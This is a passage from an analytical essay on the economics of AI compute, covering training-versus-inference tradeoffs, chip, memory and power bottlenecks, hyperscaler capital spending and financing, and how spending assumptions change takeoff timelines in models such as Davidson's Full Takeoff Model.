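The table applies this rule to three of the techniques Epoch AI lists. It assumes a constant rate of exchange across each technique's full range, which is only roughly true.

| Technique | Training compute exchanged | Inference compute exchanged | Best part for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more data | 1.2 orders of magnitude | 0.7 | 37% |
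| Searching through possible moves, as game-playing programs do | 1.6 | 1.6 | 50% |
| Trying many answers and checking them cheaply | 3 | 6 | 67% |

All three results are within a factor of two of each other. One use would take ten times as much compute as the other only if the exchange were about ten to one, and Epoch AI found no technique close to that.

The rule doesn't depend on the number of customers. When α and β are equal and demand for answers of the same quality grows a hundredfold, the developer should spend ten times as much on training and use a tenth as much compute per answer. Training and total inference then both grow tenfold.

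OpenAI's 2024 spending fits this only if training is defined broadly. The final training runs of its released models cost $480 million, or 19% of what it spent on those runs and inference combined. If research, experiments and unreleased models also count as training, the share is 71%. Including them is reasonable because a developer pays for a better algorithm once and then uses it for every customer, as it does with a trained model. The boundary between training and inference is also becoming less clear. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, points out that developers can use inference during training as well as to serve customers.

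The rule fails once developers can't save any more inference compute. Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* (2023) found that running a model over its lifetime often takes far more compute than training it, which could mean that developers had not yet made all the savings available. If they make all of them and demand keeps growing, inference will come to use most of the compute. The same would happen if AI could already do every task and further training brought no improvement. If the largest training run then stayed the same size while the world's compute grew 25% a year, training's share of compute would halve about every three years.

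Research would outlast training in that case. In Restrepo's long run, AI algorithms have reached their final efficiency, so there is nothing left to train, but some compute goes into science because discoveries make all other compute more productive. His formula for the best fraction gives 13% to 15% if compute grows at 10% to 30% a year. (This uses *GATE*'s settings for patience and consumption, and the estimate by Bloom and colleagues of how hard ideas are to find.)

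The training fraction counts only the largest run, so it is much smaller than the share of all compute that goes to training and research, even while that share is half. Suppose the leading developer has 30% of the world's compute and puts a fifth of its training and research compute into one run. The training fraction is then 50% × 30% × 20%, or 3%. The table applies this fraction to three of the cases above, assuming that output grows 3% and that all work, human and AI combined, earns 60% of output.

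| Case | Compute's income share | Compute share | Training share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of tasks automated, 1 million AI workers per person | 1.6% | 1.4% | 0.04% |
| 90% of tasks automated, 10,000 AI workers per person | 13% | 11% | 0.3% |
| Compute earns the whole wage bill | 60% | 54% | 1.6% |

Davidson's ceiling of 1% of GWP for a single run lies between the last two rows. In the middle row, the largest run would need about 9% of the world's AI compute to reach that ceiling, which is close to the most Davidson thinks one run could use.

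## What could hold spending below the modelled path?

Chip production is the first limit on compute spending, because buyers already want more AI chips than the industry can make. Money may be the next, since three of the four largest buyers spent more cash in the third quarter of 2026 than their businesses brought in. Davidson's growth rate of 22% already allows for slow factory building, but his model doesn't allow for companies running out of money or customers.

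### Factories, packaging and power

A factory makes the processor for an AI server, a packaging plant joins it to stacks of very fast memory, and the finished server needs a building with enough electricity. Whichever of these is scarcest limits how many servers can run.

Packaging capacity seemed to be the constraint on spending in July 2026, when TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts it was so tight that it limited his customers' growth (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, TSMC, 2026). In October the company expected supply to be even tighter in 2027, 박 (2026) reported in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*. TSMC said it still expected this after checking whether customers had the electricity and money to use the chips.

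Wei said it now takes five to seven years to develop a new manufacturing process, build factories for it and reach high volume. Adding capacity to an existing process is faster. According to Wallstreetcn's *台积电法说会* (2026), a transcript of the October call, TSMC is building nearly 20 factories and expects to more than double its capacity for the newest generation of chips in 2027. The company's total capacity has usually grown far more slowly, by a mid to high single-digit percentage a year according to 박. Several factories for the previous generation also start production in 2027 and 2028.

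TSMC also has a reason to build less than its customers ask for, since it would be left with the empty factories if demand fell short. Wei said he believed what each customer told him about its needs, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". TSMC's capital expenditure for 2026 is $60–64 billion, about a twelfth of what Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend. Analysts' forecasts for 2027 average $75 billion, and the highest, from UBS, is $90 billion.

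Larger projects run into slower suppliers. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates the wait at each scale.

| A developer's investment in compute | What it has to wait for | Estimated wait |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rented chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Delivery of its own chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | A new data centre | 1–2 years |
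| $10–30 billion | A very large data centre and a power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | A major upgrade of a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

Investors who want to see what one step earns before they pay for the next have to wait longer each time, by about a year for each tenfold increase in compute. If OpenAI's compute kept growing at 2.2 times a year, it would be worth a trillion dollars around 2030, but Epoch AI thinks longer waits would delay that to about 2035. The delay is a rough guess, and later in the same article Epoch AI puts the added wait at eight months per tenfold increase, possibly only four. OpenAI has also grown faster than the trend so far, with a 2026 compute budget roughly three times the previous year's.

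At any single site, a shortage of electricity takes longer to fix than a shortage of chips, because the largest American power plants have taken two to six years to build. Some projects avoid the usual waits. xAI, for example, finished its first Colossus data centre, with more than 100,000 chips, in 122 days. TSMC sent its own staff to inspect power supplies and building sites in the United States, and Wei told investors that the cloud companies were well prepared. Investors would have liked that answer, but TSMC would also lose a lot of money if it were wrong.

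*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Microsoft has already cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion, to $170 billion, because other companies were late in delivering data-centre capacity. It puts the four companies' combined plans at $720–740 billion, slightly below the $745 billion used so far. The midpoint of that range lowers their share of GWP from 0.58% to 0.57%.

### Memory, and paying more for the same chips

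The shortage of memory has raised prices more than the shortage of processors. Sales of high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind packaged with AI processors, rose from about $4 billion in 2023 to an estimated $77 billion in 2026, according to The National's *AI has developed a memory problem* (2026). Its makers also produce ordinary memory, and moving capacity towards AI has made both scarce. The price of a memory kit for home computers rose from $52 in June 2025 to $250 in September 2026.

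In a shortage, much of any extra spending goes to higher prices. Suppose buyers spent $400 billion last year on 10 million chips, at $40,000 each. This year they have $800 billion, but factories can supply only 15 million chips of the same quality. The price rises to about $53,300, so twice the spending buys only 50% more FLOP.

Of the additional $400 billion, $200 billion pays for 5 million more chips at the old price. The other $200 billion goes to suppliers through the price increase on all 15 million chips. In the spending identity, if GWP stays the same, the compute share doubles and FLOP per dollar falls by a quarter. In continuous growth rates, computation therefore grows by 69.3% − 28.8% = 40.5%. A forecaster who saw only the doubled budget and assumed that a dollar would buy 1.4 times as many FLOP as the year before would have predicted 2.8 times as much computation, when the actual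 increase was to 1.5 times.

Company accounts suggest that something like this is happening on a smaller scale. *Amazon lifts 2026 capex to US$220 billion* (Chen, 2026) reported that Amazon raised its 2026 budget by about $20 billion and attributed the increase to memory prices. The extra money buys no more computation than Amazon had already planned. According to Tom's Hardware, Microsoft attributed $25 billion of its then $190 billion budget to higher prices for memory and other components.

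Evertiq's *Memory to account for 68% of cloud giant CapEx by 2027* (2026) reports the most extreme estimate, a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that higher prices and larger orders will raise memory to 47% of the large cloud companies' capital expenditure in 2026 and 68% in 2027. The 2027 figure is hard to believe. Applied to the $745 billion for 2026 and Bank of America's forecast of $1,163 billion for 2027, the percentages imply that spending on memory will rise from $350 billion to $791 billion, while spending on everything else, including processors and buildings, will fall from $395 billion to $372 billion. TSMC would be unlikely to double its newest capacity if its customers were about to spend less on processors. Either memory's share will be smaller than TrendForce expects or total spending will be higher than Bank of America expects.

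Memory and server prices are still rising. In November 2026, TechRadar's *AI server giants including HPE, Dell and more are reportedly hiking prices* reported, citing JPMorgan, that memory prices had risen more than 400% since the start of 2024. The increase for servers with AI chips is smaller, at least 20% to 30%, because memory is a smaller part of their cost. Nvidia has told large customers to expect a further rise of more than 15% on systems shipped from early 2027. The memory maker Micron expects supply to be tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026, and the chairman of SK Group, the parent of another large producer, has said the shortage could last until 2030.

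Buyers can also buy earlier when they expect prices to rise. A Dell'Oro analyst suspected that some had done this in early 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Dell’Oro* (2026). If so, a little of the spending in this year's compute share would otherwise have come next year.

Some suppliers respond to a shortage by rationing rather than raising prices, so a shortage doesn't always raise spending. Wei said TSMC would not suddenly charge four or five times as much because its customers could not survive that, though he joked that he was jealous of a memory company's 86% gross margin. When a supplier holds its price down, buyers who can't get chips don't spend the money, and compute's share of world output stays lower. The memory shortage has pushed measured spending up, while the shortage at TSMC has probably held it down. Both shortages leave buyers with less computation than their budgets would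 otherwise have bought.

High prices also help end a shortage because they fund new factories. Once those open, FLOP could rise quickly even if the compute share stops growing.

### Who is paying?

Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) says that even four highly profitable technology companies can no longer pay for their data centres from their own profits, as the largest companies could until recently. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had a combined free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital expenditure) of −$45.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with +$36.4 billion a year earlier, according to Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*, which summarises a Financial Times report. Microsoft still had $18.6 billion, so the four companies' combined free cash flow was about −$27 billion for the quarter.

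They have covered the difference by borrowing and selling shares. They and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, and Goldman Sachs expects their debt to grow by another $400 billion in 2027, according to LaC News24. Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion from investors and Meta $95 billion. Those two sales would cover the $163 billion shortfall that Bank of America forecasts for the industry in 2027.

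Funding seems to be available for at least another year, but it is getting more expensive. The four companies lost about $900 billion of market value in one day after their third-quarter results. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) describes rising borrowing costs and a worldwide sell-off in technology shares. Some of the new money also comes from companies that stand to gain from AI spending. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, which all sell chips, are backing Meta's share sale.

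The case for continuing to spend is that revenue is growing too. Google's cloud business took in $30.7 billion in the third quarter, 103% more than a year earlier, and Amazon's took in $46 billion, 39% more. Their combined revenue was $77 billion, while Alphabet and Amazon's capital expenditure was $127 billion. Much of the revenue has nothing to do with AI, and not all the capital expenditure is for the cloud. But a growing business doesn't have to earn back the cost of its equipment in the year it buys it. After the first-quarter results, Jefferies analyst Brent Thill said revenue growth justified the spending and called the pessimists' argument "garbage", according to Tom's Hardware.

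Anthropic's finances give a clearer view of AI revenue because the company had to publish them before selling shares. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, about 14 times as much as a year earlier, and it spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. In the second quarter it made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion on revenue of $11.6 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, but this figure is less certain because it comes from Bloomberg, not the company's filing. If it is right, quarterly revenue growth slowed from about 150% in the second quarter to 45% in the third.

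Anthropic has also promised to buy a great deal of compute. Mowshowitz puts its commitments at roughly $800 billion, six times the $131 billion it has on hand. Cloud companies are building data centres partly on the strength of such promises, so if the developers' revenue disappointed, the builders would lose money as well. (Anthropic's payments for compute are also part of the cloud companies' revenue, so the two shouldn't be added together.)

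### How much revenue would each share need?

The formula that linked chip owners' income to their spending also gives the revenue they need. For spending of I dollars a year:

required revenue = I × (r + d) / (g + d)

Here r is the return investors want, d is the share of the equipment's value lost each year, and g is the growth rate of the stock of equipment. With a return of 10%, a loss of 25%, and a stock that grows with world output at 5% a year in dollars, the fraction is 0.35/0.30, or about 1.17.

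Customers have to pay more than this, because AI developers have other costs. Anthropic spent 55% of its revenue on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. If that were typical, customers' payments would be the required revenue divided by 0.55. With a GWP of $128 trillion, the results are as follows.

| Compute share | Yearly spending on compute | Revenue its owners need | Customers' payments for AI | Payments as a share of GWP |
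|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1.3 trillion | $1.5 trillion | $2.7 trillion | 2.1% |
| 3% | $3.8 trillion | $4.5 trillion | $8.2 trillion | 6.4% |
| 10% | $12.8 trillion | $14.9 trillion | $27 trillion | 21% |

Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was equivalent to $46 billion a year. Keeping compute spending at 1% of world output would require nearly 60 times that much revenue. At 10%, customers would be paying AI companies between a third and a half of what the world now pays its workers, which is possible only if AI does a large part of those workers' jobs.

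The return investors require affects payments more than the depreciation rate does. If investors required a 20% return, payments at a 1% share would rise from $2.7 trillion to $3.5 trillion. If equipment lost half its value each year, payments would fall slightly, to $2.5 trillion, because the same spending would maintain a smaller stock.

While spending is growing fast, the industry can get by with much lower payments, because much of its equipment is so new that it has had little time to lose value or earn a return. If the stock grows at 60% a year, the fraction is only 0.41, and a 1% share needs payments of about $1 trillion. This makes a boom easy to sustain, but a slowdown is dangerous. If growth in the stock fell from 60% to 5% and spending stayed at 1% of GWP, the payments needed would almost triple.

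Companies can recover some of their AI spending without selling AI. Meta, for instance, can earn its money back through better advertising.

### Will customers pay, and who keeps the money?

Businesses are signing up quickly, but the typical commitment is still modest. According to Hindustan Times, the number of organisations paying Anthropic $100,000 or more a year rose from under 1,000 to almost 12,000 in twelve months, and they include more than half of the Fortune 500. But a large company can spend $100,000 on trials in one department, and only about 250 customers spend $10 million or more. To reach the trillions in the table, firms would have to reorganise their work around AI, and they have usually been slow to do this with earlier technologies. Many customers also pay by use, so they could cut back as fast as they signed up.

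A developer may earn little from an AI product even when people use it heavily. Google's management has acknowledged that AI answers don't yet earn as much advertising revenue as traditional search links, according to Finance.ua. Its search revenue growth slowed from 19% in the first quarter to 12% in the third. Google is spending heavily on a product that partly replaces a more profitable one, although it would probably lose users to a competitor if it stopped.

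Falling prices are a more general problem. If developers halve the price of an answer, customers have to buy twice as many to keep revenue the same, and competition can force the price down even if they don't. But Wei expects wider use of open models, which anyone can run without paying the developer, to lower the cost of using AI and increase demand for advanced chips. In that case compute spending could keep growing, but cloud companies and ordinary businesses would have to pay for it, because developers of the largest models could no longer afford to.

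### Government limits and deliberate restraint

A refused grid connection or a delayed permit can stop spending at a data centre site, however much money the owner has. US federal environmental reviews took an average of about four and a half years between 2010 and 2018, though Epoch AI expects politics to make them less of an obstacle now.

American export controls ban the sale of the most advanced chips to Chinese companies but let them use those chips remotely, as LaC News24 notes. While chips are scarce, other buyers take the ones Chinese companies can't buy, so the controls probably affect where the compute is more than how much the world spends on it.

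OpenAI paused training of its latest models in September 2026 after safety incidents, as the Associated Press reported. A pause like this lowers the training share immediately, but the chips can still serve customers and orders for new ones continue. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for slower development across the industry, but Mowshowitz reads the company's prospectus to mean that it won't slow down alone. An agreement binding every developer could also reduce chip orders, and talk of one was among the reasons Asian chip shares fell in October.

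### Does growth slow from 2027?

In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*, Ord expected only a little slowing in AI progress in 2026 and "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He was writing about progress, not spending, but slower progress could hold spending down because progress is what investors are paying for.

Ord's argument starts with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from whether it succeeds. Developers began with small amounts of it, so they could increase it quickly. Ord thinks they can still expand it about tenfold before it uses as much compute as the earlier stage of training on text, and perhaps another tenfold after that. Any further increase would then require a larger total budget. Reinforcement learning also works best on tasks with answers that a computer can check, so he thinks benchmark results overstate progress on other tasks.

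Larger budgets bring small gains by some measures. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord said that halving a model's remaining error takes a million times as much compute. If error is proportional to compute raised to the power −a, then 10^(6a) = 2 and a is about 0.05. A tenfold larger budget therefore cuts error by only about 11%.

But customers don't pay for lower error as such. If the last 11% lets a model finish a job without supervision, it may be worth more than all the earlier improvements. A participant in the thread raised this objection with Ord by quoting OpenAI's argument that stronger models bring in more customers, whose payments fund the next round of compute. Anthropic's revenue in 2026 fits OpenAI's account better than Ord's, but one year of fast growth from a small base can't show that such growth would continue at a hundred times the scale.

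*Slowdown After 2028* argues that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* replies that better algorithms and hardware would keep effective compute growing even if AI investment stopped rising as a share of GDP. Part of that reply assumes that hardware will provide 1.4 times as many FLOP per dollar each year, which is doubtful while server prices are rising.

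Companies are planning for more growth. SpaceX expects to invest $88 billion in 2026 and plans to spend $278 billion on data centres in 2027. If Bank of America's forecast for the large cloud companies doesn't already include SpaceX, adding the $278 billion would bring the total to $1.44 trillion, or 1.1% of GWP. In January, TSMC predicted that its AI revenue would grow by a mid- to high-50s percentage a year over five years, and in July Wei said the outlook had become even stronger. He expects strong demand until 2029 or 2030, though he couldn't rule out a dip before then.

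Spending by the four largest buyers is rising by about 80% in 2026, and Bank of America's forecast implies growth of 56% in 2027. The increase in dollars would still be larger in 2027, at $418 billion compared with $335 billion in 2026. Buyers are still waiting for chips and new factories are due to open, so spending looks unlikely to fall in 2027 unless investors stop lending.

Spending in the years after that depends much more on revenue. If the cloud companies' spending grew 56% a year, it would reach the $4.4 trillion already calculated for 2030. Under the table's assumptions, but with the stock growing at 56%, customers would by then have to pay about $3.5 trillion a year for AI, some 75 times what Anthropic was earning in the second quarter of 2026. Even if Anthropic's competitors already earn several times as much as it does, revenue would have to more than double every year to reach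 $3.5 trillion. Spending growth is therefore more likely than not to fall below 56% a year before 2030.

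## How much do spending assumptions change AI forecasts?

A slowdown in spending could delay advanced AI by about a year or by most of a decade, depending on how far AI research can advance without more chips. Davidson estimated that assuming faster growth in training budgets than Cotra did brought full automation only about two years closer. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) found in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that slower compute growth from about 2028 could delay one milestone by seven years.

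### The Full Takeoff Model's dates

For the 2023 results, Davidson and Epoch AI ran the Full Takeoff Model 10,000 times with inputs drawn at random from the ranges Davidson found plausible. *Monte Carlo analysis*, a results page on the model's website, gives median dates of 2036 for wake-up, 2038 for AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, and 2043 for AI that could automate them all. The median takeoff lasts 2.9 years, which differs from the five-year gap between the last two dates because each median is calculated separately. With Davidson's best guess for every input, full automation comes in 2044 after a takeoff of about five years.

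The range is very wide. A tenth of the runs reach full automation before 2030, and another tenth don't reach it this century.

Davidson also estimated how much several assumptions move the date.

| Change in assumption | Full automation comes earlier by |
|---|---|
| Training budgets take a faster-growing share of world output than in Cotra's model | about 2 years |
| AI speeds up research and raises output before full automation | about 6 years |
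| Algorithms improve faster than Cotra assumed | 2–5 years |
| AI can make up for less training by computing for longer on each task | about 5 years |
| The median training requirement is 10³¹ effective FLOP instead of 10³⁶ | about 10 years |

Spending has the smallest effect, but the first row compares two paths in which spending rises quickly. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament expected spending to grow far more slowly, which was the main reason their inputs moved Cotra's date to about 2090.

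The training requirement has the largest effect on the forecasts. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), both the Full Takeoff Model and *GATE* base their training requirement on Cotra's method and then add the effect of automating AI research. An error in her estimate would therefore bias all three forecasts in the same direction.

### Changing only the spending

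Davidson's summary includes a simpler calculation that leaves out automation, which makes it easy to change one spending assumption at a time. Let G be the number of orders of magnitude of effective compute between AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them. Let F be the orders of magnitude by which the training fraction can still rise, and s the yearly growth from everything else, also in orders of magnitude. If takeoff lasts long enough for the training fraction to reach its ceiling, then:

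years of takeoff = (G − F) / s

Davidson's best guesses of G = 4, F = 1 and s = 0.4 give a takeoff of 7.5 years, which he rounds to 8. World spending on FLOP, growing at 22% a year, accounts for about 0.1 of s, and better hardware and software account for the rest. In Davidson's summary, the training fraction grows at 72% a year until it reaches its ceiling, which adds another 0.31 orders of magnitude a year. A takeoff that ends before the fraction reaches its ceiling lasts G / (s + 0.31) years. The table varies the spending assumptions and keeps the rest fixed.

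| Spending assumption | Takeoff if G = 4 | Takeoff if G = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's best guess | 7.5 years | 2.8 years |
| World spending grows at 10% | 8.6 years | 3.0 years |
| World spending grows at 40% | 6.3 years | 2.5 years |
| Training fraction grows at 110% instead of 72% | 7.5 years | 2.5 years |
| Training fraction can rise a hundredfold | 5.6 years | 2.8 years |
| Training fraction can't rise | 10 years | 5 years |
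| Spending on the largest run doesn't grow at all | 13 years | 6.6 years |

Varying the growth rate of world spending across the whole range Davidson thought likely changes takeoff by little more than two years. How much the training fraction can still grow matters more. Cutting the distance from four orders of magnitude to two matters more than any spending assumption except stopping growth altogether.

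The ceiling of 1% of GWP has no effect here. In the 7.5-year case, the largest run's share of GWP rises about 40-fold. If that share started at 0.002%, the upper estimate for OpenAI's largest run this year, it would end at about 0.08%, so even a ceiling of 0.1% would have no effect.

AI spending has boomed since Davidson wrote, and the world is now buying between 1.7 and 7 times as many chips as he expected on his 22% path. The range depends on how much of the largest buyers' AI spending goes on chips and how far chip prices have risen. By the same arithmetic, at 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, that lead equals roughly half a year to two years.

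Davidson ranked none of the spending inputs among the seven most important for takeoff speed. That ranking comes from what Epoch AI calls a "superficial sensitivity analysis", which changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their defaults. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a review of Davidson's work, warns that this method can mislead when the effect of one input depends on another. In the table, for example, letting the training fraction rise a hundredfold instead of tenfold cuts about two years from a long takeoff but nothing from a short one. The reviewer recommended averaging each input's effect over many values of the others, and testing inputs in pairs.

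The ranking also counts some of the influence of spending under other inputs. The training requirement, Davidson's top input, matters partly because if full automation needs little compute, takeoff begins while the largest training run still uses a small fraction of the world's chips. Developers can then reach full automation by using more of the chips that already exist.

### Why early spending can lengthen takeoff

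Suppose developers raise the training fraction tenfold before AI can do 20% of tasks, instead of afterwards. They reach the 20% mark about two and a half years sooner, but then have only cheaper hardware, better algorithms and growing world spending to rely on. Takeoff lasts ten years instead of 7.5, and full automation arrives on the same date either way, because by then the training fraction has reached its ceiling in both cases. The takeoff is slower only in the sense that it starts earlier. (If AI speeds up research along the way, the earlier start also brings the end somewhat closer.)

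In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson argues that rapidly using more of the world's chips is central to takeoffs of less than a year.

*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* gives a reason to doubt that early spending makes later AI progress more gradual. It assumes that explosive progress starts at a fixed level of capability. If that level takes 10³² effective FLOP, developers could reach it with 10²⁸ physical FLOP and software 10,000 times as efficient as in 2020, or with 10²⁹ physical FLOP and software only 1,000 times as efficient. The second route needs a bigger budget and leaves less room to add chips afterwards, but ten times as much room to improve algorithms. In the model, algorithms have the most room for improvement, and AI uses up that room fastest. Early spending could therefore mean that more of the later progress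 comes from algorithms, which improve quickly, and less from adding chips, which is slower.

### Can harder automation bring investment forward?

In the Full Takeoff Model, assuming that the hardest tasks are harder to automate can make investors increase AI spending sooner. One critic traced this to the model's code, which takes as inputs the compute needed for full automation and the gap between that and the compute needed to automate 20% of tasks. The code then spaces out all the other tasks, including the easiest, in proportion to the gap.

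| | Best guess | Full automation is 1,000 times harder |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for all tasks | 10³⁶ FLOP | 10³⁹ FLOP |
| Compute for 20% of tasks | 10³² FLOP | 10³² FLOP |
| Compute for 6% of tasks (wake-up) | 10³⁰·⁷ FLOP | 10²⁹·⁷ FLOP |

The requirement for 20% of tasks is the same in both columns, but widening the gap above it also widens the gap below it. The wake-up threshold therefore falls tenfold, and investors wake up about two and a half years earlier. It is strange that an assumption about the hardest tasks would have this effect. The critic rewrote the code so that the thresholds below 20% stay where they are. Investors then wake up at the same time in both cases, and takeoff in the harder case lasts 11 years instead of about 8.6.

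Davidson replied that if tasks are bunched together above the 20% mark, they are probably bunched together below it too. That seems a reasonable default, but he also expected the step from 1% to 20% of tasks to be at least about as large as the step from 20% to 100%. With his best guesses, the code instead makes the lower step 1.9 orders of magnitude and the upper step four. Adjusting the critic's version of the code to fit Davidson's stated view brings the dates forward by a little over two years.

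The assumed spacing of the easiest tasks can change the forecast as much as Davidson's entire disagreement with Cotra about training budgets, even though he never meant it as a statement about investors. It affects both the timing of investor wake-up and how early AI starts helping with research.

The spacing also affects how to interpret the current boom. Wake-up had happened by the summer of 2026 in only about a tenth of the 10,000 runs. If companies are spending heavily because AI can already automate 6% of cognitive tasks, the world is probably close to the fastest tenth of the runs, which reach full automation before 2030. But investors may have moved before AI could do that much. Davidson expected impressive demonstrations to attract money, and *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an Astral Codex Ten article about the model, says even rigged ones could. In that case, AI is no closer to doing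 the work than he thought, and the boom brings automation forward by only the half a year to two years that the extra chips provide.

### What happens if compute growth slows?

Whitfill and colleagues measure AI progress by time horizon, a metric from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take to do software tasks that the model completes half the time. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while the compute that developers used for research and training also grew exponentially.

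Their theory has two equations. The time horizon Y depends on effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A. Algorithmic efficiency improves at a rate that depends on E, the compute used for experiments:

Y = F(A × C)

yearly gain in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The parameter β sets how much harder new ideas become to find, and λ sets how strongly experiments speed up the search. Over time, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If training and experiments keep the same shares of total research compute, R, the result is:

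g(Y) = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g(R)

γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. Since Y and R both grew at steady rates, γ must have been constant. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

To test this, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, because models in a family share algorithms. A single slope relating compute to time horizon explained 91% of the variation within each combination of model family and benchmark, and 95% after they corrected for how efficiently each model used its training compute. The test covered only two families, and the gains appear to level off for the largest models.

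One forecast uses OpenAI's projection of its compute spending to 2030, then assumes that spending keeps growing at the 2029–30 rate and that FLOP per dollar keeps improving at its rate since 2018. Under these assumptions, compute growth slows from about 2028. The slowdown delays AI that completes month-long tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033, and AI that completes them 80% of the time by seven years.

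The delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. If growth halves, each later doubling takes 14 months instead of seven. A milestone eight doublings away when the slowdown begins would come almost five years late.

By the same formula, if training budgets stopped rising as a share of world output, compute's continuous growth rate would be only the sum of the rates for world output and FLOP per dollar. If FLOP per dollar doubles every two and a half years, it adds 28 percentage points a year to that sum. By comparison, OpenAI's compute and its models' time horizons grew at nearly the same rate, about 119% a year in continuous terms.

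| GWP growth at a fixed share | Compute growth | Doubling time of the time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 31% | 27 months |
| 10% | 38% | 22 months |
| 30% | 58% | 14 months |

Growth of 30% in world output would halve the doubling time, but even explosive growth wouldn't bring back the seven-month pace. That would require spending a rising share of output on AI compute, or much faster progress in hardware.

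The weak point is the assumption that algorithms improve only through experiments that use compute. Researchers, whether human or AI, don't appear in the second equation, so AI in the model can never speed up its own development by doing research. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and note that their forecast holds only until such a speed-up begins. They also show that adding human researchers changes little if hiring slows along with compute growth, which is plausible because the same investment pays for both. The comparison within model families doesn't test whether algorithms improve only through experiments, because it holds algorithms fixed.

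METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), predicted a milder effect. METR expected limits on compute to slow the growth of time horizons "somewhat", with more investment in algorithms partly offsetting the slowdown. It also expected AI to automate a substantial part of AI research once time horizons reached tens of hours, which would shorten the remaining time until AI could complete month-long tasks.

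Time horizons have since grown faster. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, less than half the earlier seven months. OpenAI's compute spending has doubled or tripled each year, which is not much faster than its compute grew before. Something besides the quantity of compute therefore seems to have contributed. One possibility is reinforcement learning, which developers could expand quickly from a small base. Another is help from AI itself, which the equations leave out.

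### Can research speed itself up without more chips?

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, including Whitfill, work out how much AI would have to help with research for progress to keep accelerating without more human researchers or compute. Their baseline model holds training compute fixed. In it, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds further improvements.

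The answer depends on elasticities, meaning the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Progress accelerates if:

effect of algorithmic efficiency on further gains + (effect of capability on further gains × effect of efficiency on capability) > 1

The first term covers ideas becoming harder or easier to find, and the product in brackets is AI's contribution. Suppose, for illustration, that the first term is 0.4 and a 1% gain in efficiency makes AI 0.5% more capable. The product must then exceed 0.6, so a 1% gain in capability needs to raise the yearly gains by more than 1.2%. If it raises them by less, progress on fixed compute gradually slows.

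In an extension of the model, AI also raises economic output, which pays for more compute. The strength of this loop is again the product of its steps. If a 1% gain in capability raised output by 0.1%, and every later step passed the increase on in full, the economic loop would add at most 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.05, to the total. That would push the total past 1 only if the research loop were already close to 1. Once AI does most of the work in the economy, the same gain in capability would raise output by much more.

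Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI progress could accelerate without more compute only if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests of AI, made AI research at least 15% more productive. They use engineers' reported productivity gains to estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. On that evidence, AI progress still depends on growing inputs, including larger compute budgets. The 9% is a rough estimate, though, and they see ample evidence that the figure has been rising.

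In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson puts the chance of self-sustaining acceleration at about 65% once AI has fully automated software research. He expects such an acceleration to improve software by two to three orders of magnitude before it runs out. He started from 50%, based on how quickly image-recognition programs had become more efficient. He raised this to 85% because research can make AI more capable as well as more efficient, then lowered it twice because of compute.

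Davidson's first reduction, to 70%, was for experiments. If software becomes twice as efficient, a given experiment takes half as much computation, so a fixed stock of chips is enough as long as each doubling of efficiency needs no more than twice as many experiments as the last. He doubted that the number of experiments needed would grow faster than this. Experiments that make AI more capable are a bigger problem, because more capable models may take more computation to test. He would be surprised if a lack of experiments prevented the acceleration from starting, but not if it ended the acceleration after a hundredfold improvement.

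The other reduction, to 65%, allowed for the possibility that researchers find better algorithms mainly by moving to larger computers. A comparison of chess programs gives mixed evidence. To match the 1998 program Fritz at an old hardware scale, the 2021 program Stockfish needed about 1/100 of the computation. At a scale 100 times larger, it needed about 1/500, as expected if newer algorithms suit bigger machines. But Stockfish's lead in playing strength was smaller at the larger scale, about 800 rating points compared with 1,000.

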